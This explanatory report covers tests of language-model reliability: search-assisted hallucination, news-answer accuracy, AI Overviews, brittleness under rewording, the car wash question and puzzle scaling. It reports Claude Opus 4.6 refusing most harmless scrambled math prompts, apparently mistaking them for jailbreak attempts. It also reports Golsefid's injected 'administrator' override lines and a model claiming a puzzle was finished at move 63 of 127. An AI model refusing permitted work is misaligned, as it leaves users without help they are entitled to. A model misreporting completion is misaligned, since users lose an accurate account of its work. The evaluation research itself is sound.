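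| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% → 38.2% | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references for both models. Unsupported content fell less, by about two-thirds for Claude and by less than a third for GPT-5.2. With search, GPT-5.2 usually cited a real paper, but the papers didn't support about half of what it wrote about them. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details are often only in the full text. Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2 did, and research papers less often, which may explain part of the gap between the models.

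Search didn't help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Mistakes also carried over within a conversation. Depending on the model and the field, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model's input includes its earlier answers. It may therefore be better to start a new conversation than to continue one that contains a wrong reference.

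These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose difficult questions and counted true claims with bad citations as hallucinations. The judging system agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of its decisions about content, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so the comparison between the columns is more useful than the rates themselves.

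### Journalists' tests of news answers

In February 2025, the BBC published one of the first large tests of chatbots with web access. The test, run in December 2024, put questions about the news to four products: ChatGPT Enterprise with GPT-4o, Copilot Pro, the standard version of Gemini, and Perplexity Pro. Reviewers found a significant problem in 51% of 362 answers. The errors DIGIT lists include ChatGPT's statements that Rishi Sunak was still prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon was still first minister of Scotland.

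The following month, Columbia Journalism Review published the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It compared eight AI search tools and concluded that all were bad at citing news.

For the larger study of October 2025, the BBC and the EBU recruited 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. A problem counted as significant if, for example, it could materially mislead a reader.

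| Assistant | Model | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | Not specified | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | Not specified | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45% of the answers had a significant problem of some kind, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The accuracy figure was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. Gemini's bad overall result came almost entirely from its sourcing. In 42% of its answers it gave no direct link, and in 54% evaluators found attributions, such as "according to Radio France", that were wrong or impossible to check.

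The wording of the questions may have made this worse. Each one began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles.

Accuracy depended heavily on the topic. Not counting problems with sources, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants often combined articles from different dates when a story was changing quickly.

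In the BBC's own share of the answers, the proportion with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The proportion with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which probably hides some progress. But the organisers had to choose the questions earlier in the second round, so fewer concerned breaking news, which may exaggerate the progress.

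The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their articles. Hiding the assistants' names prevented reviewers from favouring one company, but they could still be strict with all four. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

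### False pages and missing corrections

Searching the web exposes a chatbot to pages written to deceive. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked several chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot repeated a false figure from AmigoNews.net, which NewsGuard describes as part of a network of fake news sites. The cited page existed and supported the claim, so checking the citation alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

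NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the responses of ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, a period in which many of them gained web search. The share of responses that repeated false claims in the news rose from 18% to 35%, while the share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses rose from 51% to 65%. If all of those were correct, the share of correct responses minus the share of false ones barely changed, falling from 33 to 30 percentage points. The chatbots had started to answer questions they used to decline, and they got many of them wrong.

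In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the results of a trial that began in February. Before publishing an article about a false claim, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after the article appeared. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

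Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. A single entry on its list can also cover several models, as when four made the same mistake about the date of a protest march in a video.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the interface for software developers, which differs from the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. These are reasonable objections to treating the trial as a measure of current chatbots, especially since two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were presumably already online.

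In the second round of questions, after Full Fact had published its article, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected their answers. A search can find a correction only after somebody has written one, and false claims often spread before that happens. Even then, a chatbot may still answer wrongly. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

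Full Fact has since started a benchmark in which it asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented old figures as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

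### Google's AI Overviews

Many people read AI-generated answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by a custom version of Gemini, above the results of some searches. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 popular searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

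The researchers used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages that Google cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, gave conflicting information about 1.4% and didn't address the remaining 7.0%. One overview wrongly described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although according to the cited pages it would only fly around it. Another listed Coachella festival tickets as available on the website AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned.

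An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so a rate of 11% means one or two unsupported claims in a typical overview. An unsupported claim can still be true, and AXS may well have sold the tickets. Some of the missing support may also have been in videos and social media posts, which the researchers couldn't check, and YouTube was the site Google cited most. Two human reviewers examined 100 of the verdicts and overturned only two, both of which had been too favorable to Google.

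Better sources may not solve the problem, because a model can misreport a credible source too. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the sites in the ordinary results on the same page. But Xu and colleagues found little connection between a source's credibility and how well it supported the claims.

Unsupported advice is most worrying in medicine. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 24,060 statements in overviews for medical questions, but could score only about half of them against a cited page. Many of the others had no citation, and for some the researchers couldn't recover all the cited pages. One overview advised a woman to keep a child awake, though none of the cited pages said to do this. The software that checked the statements was probably too strict, because in 16 of its 19 disagreements with human reviewers,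 the reviewers thought the page did support the statement.

### Chatbot users and search users

These error rates don't show that people would be better off with an ordinary search engine. People who search Google also find outdated, mistaken and dishonest pages, and may misread a good one. To compare chatbots and search engines fairly, researchers have to test both on the same questions.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July 2026, they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR doesn't name the model versions. NPR also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

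The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with the search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary results below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

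The standard is lenient towards search engines, because a user may open a false page even when a better one is listed further down. It is also lenient towards chatbots, since a misleading answer that ended with a brief doubt did not count as a complete failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google called the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The test also covers only stories that NewsGuard had already debunked, so corrections are easier for any tool to find.

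NPR examined what the tools displayed, but their effect on users also depends on what people read and believe. Researchers in Britain measured changes in belief in a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people. Talking to a chatbot about political issues increased belief in true information and reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the internet did. The result held across several issues, models and ways of instructing the chatbot. This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave people worse informed than search engines do. However, the trials didn't cover the obscure details on which chatbots most often fail, and the results are averages, so a few people could still have come away with a serious mistake.

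Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Someone who reads only the summary won't notice if a claim is unsupported or its source is unreliable. This change in behaviour could matter more as people get used to these tools.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots are now a better starting point than traditional search for finding sources on unfamiliar subjects. He recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, because the second answer is usually better.

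## Brittle reasoning and how it is tested

Web search helps when a model lacks a fact, but models also sometimes fail on school mathematics problems, which already contain all the information needed to solve them. A model may even solve a problem and then fail on a copy that differs only in a character's name.

A model is brittle if a change to the question that shouldn't matter turns its right answer into a wrong one. Over a whole set of problems, researchers usually measure brittleness as a loss of accuracy:

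Brittleness = accuracy on the original problems − accuracy on the changed problems

Testers can reword a question, which leaves the answer the same, or change its numbers, which alters the answer but keeps the method and ideally the difficulty the same. If a model gets 95% of the original questions right and 88% of the changed versions, its accuracy has dropped by seven percentage points.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey the research in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and sort failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from how models work and affect many tasks. Other failures are limited to particular fields. Robustness problems, which include brittleness, occur when a model seems to perform well but its results vary with small changes to the problem. The survey lists many changes that preserve a problem's logic, such as shuffling the options in a multiple-choice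 question, reordering the premises of an argument or renaming the variables in a program.

### Brittleness and other kinds of error

If a model gets every version of a problem wrong, the failure isn't brittle. The problem is too difficult for the model, or the model has misinterpreted it. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) gives an example from a test of Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered roughly 162 every time on a school problem whose correct answer was 342.

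A model also fails consistently when it lacks the relevant fact. If it never stored the year of Tobias Rennick's death, it cannot recall it however the user words the question. The reversal curse is a borderline case, because the model has stored the fact but can recall it in only one direction.

Random variation is harder to rule out. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, in any version. Testers give it 100 problems, once in the original form and once with new names. On average, it will score 90% on both sets, but it will get nine problems right only in the original version (100 × 0.9 × 0.1) and another nine right only in the changed version.

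A brittle model could produce the same figures. Suppose it always solves 90 of the original problems and always fails the other ten. When the names are changed, it always fails nine of those 90 and always solves nine of the ten. Its accuracy is again 90% on both sets, so the formula gives a brittleness of zero, even though the new names changed 18 of its results.

Comparing each problem with its own changed version reveals those 18 results, but the erratic model also has 18. Testers can tell the two models apart only by asking each question several times. The erratic model will get most problems right about nine times out of ten in either version, while the brittle model will go from ten correct answers out of ten to none on the same nine problems.

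### New names and numbers

Much of this research starts from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 mathematics problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. The problems are on the internet, so models may have been trained on them, which would inflate their scores. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 of the problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. According to Kutakh's summary, accuracy on the new versions differed from accuracy on the originals by up to 15%.

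A loss of this kind may occur because the model memorised the original answer or because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, point out that when a model fails after the numbers change, testers can't easily tell whether its logic or its calculation went wrong.

Kutakh repeated the comparison in May 2026 with 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the changed versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the changed version in five. In the other 977 pairs, the result was the same for both versions.

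If the changes had no effect, breaks and repairs would be about equally common, and a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 pairs came from only 100 original problems, so one awkward template could account for several of the 18 breaks. The loss is probably real but small.

Kutakh also had the model write and run computer code, which might have removed arithmetic slips, but this didn't make the model less brittle. With a single program per problem, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, though the differences between methods were small enough to be chance. A change that shouldn't matter can also help. In one problem, the model had to work out how many hours a week a man spends writing to his pen pals. When it wrote its code one step at a time, it answered 6 instead of 3 in all eight attempts at the original, but got only three of eight wrong when the names and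 numbers were changed.

Other researchers have used problems with almost no arithmetic. A typical one is "Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied such problems without changing their structure or difficulty, and found that the models' accuracy differed sharply between versions. Many models scored close to 0%, despite high scores on standard benchmarks. Control problems of a similar form showed that the models could read the text and the numbers.

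The Alice problems can detect brittleness that GSM-Symbolic misses. An earlier version of the work, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), reports that the performance of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B varied widely on these problems but not on GSM-Symbolic. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than ordinary models, though Nezhurina et al. still found large swings in their performance. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

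### Irrelevant details and rewording

A problem might ask how many pencils a teacher has left and mention that two of them are blue. The colour doesn't affect the answer, but a model may subtract two anyway. In GSM-Symbolic, adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made several kinds of changes to the same 100 school problems, each at up to five levels of severity. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In every row except the first, this percentage gives more weight to versions whose text changed more.

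| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

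The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost almost nothing from the first five changes. GPT-4o mini lost more than 20 points when the problem contained irrelevant sentences or extra background. Averaging the results across all the changes would have hidden this weakness, because rewording hardly affected GPT-4o mini.

Conflicting instructions lowered the accuracy of every model tested. Golsefid added lines to the prompts, ranging from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation up to a supposed command from an administrator, and counted only the original answer as correct. It is debatable whether a model that obeys such a line has reasoned badly, because the line is part of the user's message and a chatbot should often follow the user's latest instruction.

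### Scrambled text

For the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, published in April 2026, Golikov and colleagues took problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and changed only how the text looked. They used 13 changes, all of which a simple program could reverse. For example:

- They inserted "not not" before adjectives and numbers.
- They replaced words with their opposites and supplied a list of definitions.
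- They mixed the words or letters of two problems and asked for a solution to only one.
- They reversed the order of the letters in each word.
- They wrote the text into a grid so that it ran down one column and up the next.

Where a change needed explaining, the prompt described it in plain English. The model had to recover the original problem and then solve it.

GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, average losses reached 54%, and some changes reduced a model's accuracy to zero. All the models handled double negations and swapped words fairly well. The open-weight models did much worse when words were split into separate letters, probably because models process text as tokens rather than letter by letter.

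Scores also depended on the direction of the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts.

These losses are a less clean measure of brittleness than the losses from changing a name. The changes preserve the mathematics, but the model must also decode the text, so a wrong answer may come from a decoding mistake. Golikov and colleagues consider the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no test with people. They also stopped the models at 32,000 tokens and marked unfinished answers as wrong, so a higher limit might have reduced some of the losses. One small model, Nemotron-7B, wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems laid out around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them.

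### Is a refusal a reasoning failure?

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but its loss came from refusing most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round the model's rules, since people sometimes disguise forbidden requests this way.

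A refusal is a failure for a user who needs the problem solved. It is also a kind of brittle behaviour, because Claude would have attempted the same problem in ordinary text. But a refusal does not show whether the model could have decoded and solved the problem, so the 52% is weak evidence about its reasoning.

Leaving out the refused prompts wouldn't produce a fair score either. Claude mainly refused the prompts with rearranged symbols, which were the ones other models found hardest, so its accuracy on the rest would be misleadingly high. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately is more informative. The same problem arose with Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond.

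### The car wash question

The problems in all these tests state everything the model needs, but everyday questions often leave out what people consider obvious. One such question spread across social media in February 2026. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

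In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 models correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 was right seven times, while 33 models, including GPT-5.2, were never right. Models that chose to walk usually argued that walking such a short distance saves time and fuel.

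People made the mistake too. The data company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% correctly said to drive, a score that seven of the 53 models beat. The respondents chose between two buttons and had little reason to think for long, so some of the wrong answers probably came from hasty reading.

Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells access to language models and tools for giving them more context, and the article recommends such tools as a remedy. This is a reason to be cautious about its conclusions, but Opper published the data from every run, and others had already noticed the failure. Ten runs are also too few to prove that a model is dependable, since one that is right 75% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 tests.

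A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. On the first run, Perplexity's model Sonar correctly recommended driving, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have written reasoning switched off. This may explain many of the failures, since Wunderlich used default settings, which can leave some models with little reasoning. But it doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right every time.

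### Why one right answer isn't enough

A model might answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, or simply because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these explanations by adding a second question in which the car isn't needed. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the sensible choice. A model that takes the need for the car into account will change its answer to "walk".

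They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday decisions. The two versions of each question differ by only a few words, for example "couch" in one and "lamp" in the other. If p₁ is how often the model chooses the more demanding option (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p₂ is how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply, its selectivity is

S = p₁ − p₂

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always answers "drive" is right every time the requirement applies, but its selectivity is zero. Li and colleagues asked ten models each question seven times, using versions available in July 2026. The table gives results for five of the models and for the people who checked the questions. The researchers calculated selectivity from unrounded figures.

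| | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly when the requirement applied but ranked fourth of the ten models in selectivity, because it often assumed a requirement that wasn't there. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

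Questions like the original one, in which an object had to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models chose correctly on these 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time. On average, the models said to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted.

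Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash and measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred each answer. Six preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preferences changed with distance in nearly the same way as when the user was going for coffee, but were shifted towards driving. The need for the car therefore influenced their answers but didn't determine them. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a similar shift was enough to produce the right answer.

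### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Better instructions can greatly improve the result on the car wash question alone. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each of six prompts. With no extra instructions the model was never right. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time.

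The improvement may disappear in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instruction gave 100 right answers out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts like those companies use in their products, it gave 0 right answers out of 20 in one and 6 out of 20 in the other.

Li and colleagues used paired questions, one where a requirement applied and one where it didn't, to test three prompts on four models. One prompt asked the model to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, and the gain was small. Listing the conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's answers when the requirement applied, but it made the model more likely to assume a requirement when there was none. Jo's test had no question where the requirement was absent, so the instruction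 may simply have made the model favour driving.

### Impossible premises

Some changes to a question leave it without a correct answer. If a problem asks how long a journey took but no longer gives the speed, a good model should respond that the speed is missing. Giving the same confident number as before would be a mistake. Tests of this kind therefore complement tests of brittleness, which reward a model for keeping its answer the same.

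Golsefid rewrote the school problems in five ways that made them unanswerable, and measured how often the four models recognised it.

| Problem with the question | Recognised by the models |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 92–95% |
| Invented evidence | 78–90% |
| A value nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| An invented person or thing | 33–67% |
| An impossible premise | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

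When a problem had impossible premises, the models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The strongest model, o4-mini, was no better at spotting such premises than GPT-4o mini, and the small Phi-4-mini was much better than both. Golsefid had told the models to return a final number, which may have discouraged them from objecting. This can't be the whole explanation, because they nearly always objected when information was missing.

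All four models are small or old. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models, most of them newer, on 1,145 impossible tasks filled with distracting numbers. The tasks include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passed if it identified the problem and declined to carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

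These rates don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that another model had already failed. The scoring was also strict, since a model failed if it recognised that a task was impossible but went ahead anyway. GPT-5.5 did this on 21.7% of the tasks and raised no objection on another 32.4%. When the researchers asked about some of the failed tasks without the distracting framing, the models often showed the common sense they had failed to apply.

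### What has improved

Strong models are now much less sensitive to new names, rewording and irrelevant sentences. The largest losses on GSM-Symbolic were in 2024 models. A year later, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between one and two points from such changes, although neither was its maker's largest model.

Training may explain part of this. Developers can train models on many variations of the same problem, which Song and colleagues describe as effective but expensive and hard to extend to new subjects. A program can easily produce thousands of versions of a school mathematics problem, but everyday questions with an unstated requirement are harder to produce automatically because someone has to think of the requirement.

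GPT-5.4 shows how uneven progress has been. It lost only 3% of its accuracy on scrambled competition problems, but it was wrong more often than right on problems that required an object to be at the destination. The settings may explain part of the difference, since Golikov and colleagues used the model's highest level of reasoning and Li and colleagues used the default.

Progress on impossible tasks has been gradual. On the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored four points higher than GPT-5.4. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 53-model car wash test with the leading models of autumn 2026. The original question would be a poor test now anyway, because it has been online for months. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said models had already learned it.

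A broader set of easy questions gives some idea of how the newest models do. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with pictures, in *Humanity’s First Exam*. The prompts form 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

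The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but they were consistently right on only 85.8% of families on average. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at just over 92%. Scattered random errors could account for most of the difference between the single-answer and family scores, because a model with a steady 97% chance of being right would give four right answers in a row only about 89% of the time. The lower family scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the variations confused the models.

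Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. One picture shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones at the front without steam. There are four, but models from more than one company got it wrong.

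## Whether brittle answers show that a model cannot reason

Some critics go further than calling language models brittle. They say that brittleness proves the models don't reason at all:

1. When somebody reasons about a problem, irrelevant details don't change the answer.
2. Irrelevant details do change the answers of language models.
3. So language models match patterns from their training text and don't reason.

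Such a system is often called a "stochastic parrot", a term the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. It means a program that strings words together by probability, without regard to their meaning.

### People and reworded problems

People also fail some problems that they can solve when the wording is different. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. To test the rule, you have to turn over the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Most people leave out the 7. But if the cards show drinks and ages, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18, most people correctly turn over the cards that show "beer" and "16".

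Psychologists disagree about whether the two versions of the card task pose the same problem, since catching a rule-breaker may differ from testing whether a rule is true. Still, few would conclude from the task that people can't reason.

A more plausible standard is that a reasoner's answers rarely change with irrelevant details. Whether a model can reason then depends on how often its answers change. Changing names and numbers hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5, while adding a single irrelevant clause greatly lowered the accuracy of some 2024 models. By this standard, some models reason about some kinds of problem.

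The conclusion that the model cannot reason also goes too far. If a model fails a reworded problem, it may have relied on a superficial pattern there, but that doesn't show how it solved the others. Matching patterns doesn't exclude reasoning either. A student who recognises that a problem calls for integration by parts has matched a pattern, but still has to do the integration. The difference between pattern matching and reasoning may be one of degree, depending on how well the learned patterns extend to new cases.

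### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of how far models' reasoning abilities extend. It gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made the puzzles larger without changing the basic rules.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The usual method is to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Someone who understands the method can apply it to any number of disks.

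The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks and crossing a river. In the river puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, usually 25 times at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

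The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but less as they approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, though they were mostly far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

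### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In a reply published the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the results reflected flaws in the experiment's design, including the length of the move lists it required. The paper credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last two columns show how often a model would write a perfect list if it got 99% or 99.9% of individual moves right.

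| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect lists at 99% | Perfect lists at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0% | about 0% |

No model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could list the moves for 15 disks. But the list for eight disks fits easily, and the models were already failing at that size. Lawsen suggested that the models were ending their answers before they reached the limit, and cited an answer that included the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

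A worse flaw was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across if the boat holds only three people. The researchers still counted these puzzles as failures by the models.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures, but the test shows that the models could express a solution they had no room to write out. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because this program is a standard textbook exercise and the models may have recalled it.

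Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusions. With ten disks, the models typically made a wrong move within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves required, long before they ran out of space. Most of the models also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero didn't prevent the collapse.

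Small mistakes that add up over a long list of moves explain only part of the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly always right with five disks and almost never with eight. The table shows that an accuracy of 99% per move is too low to fit the five-disk result, and 99.9% is too high to fit the eight-disk result. The model must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles, although every move follows the same rules. With 12 disks, it sometimes went wrong before move 50, although it had got past move 100 with ten.

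*BeyondBench* (2025) describes such a failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued to move 63 and reported that the puzzle was finished, although the solution takes 127 moves.

### Later tests of the puzzles

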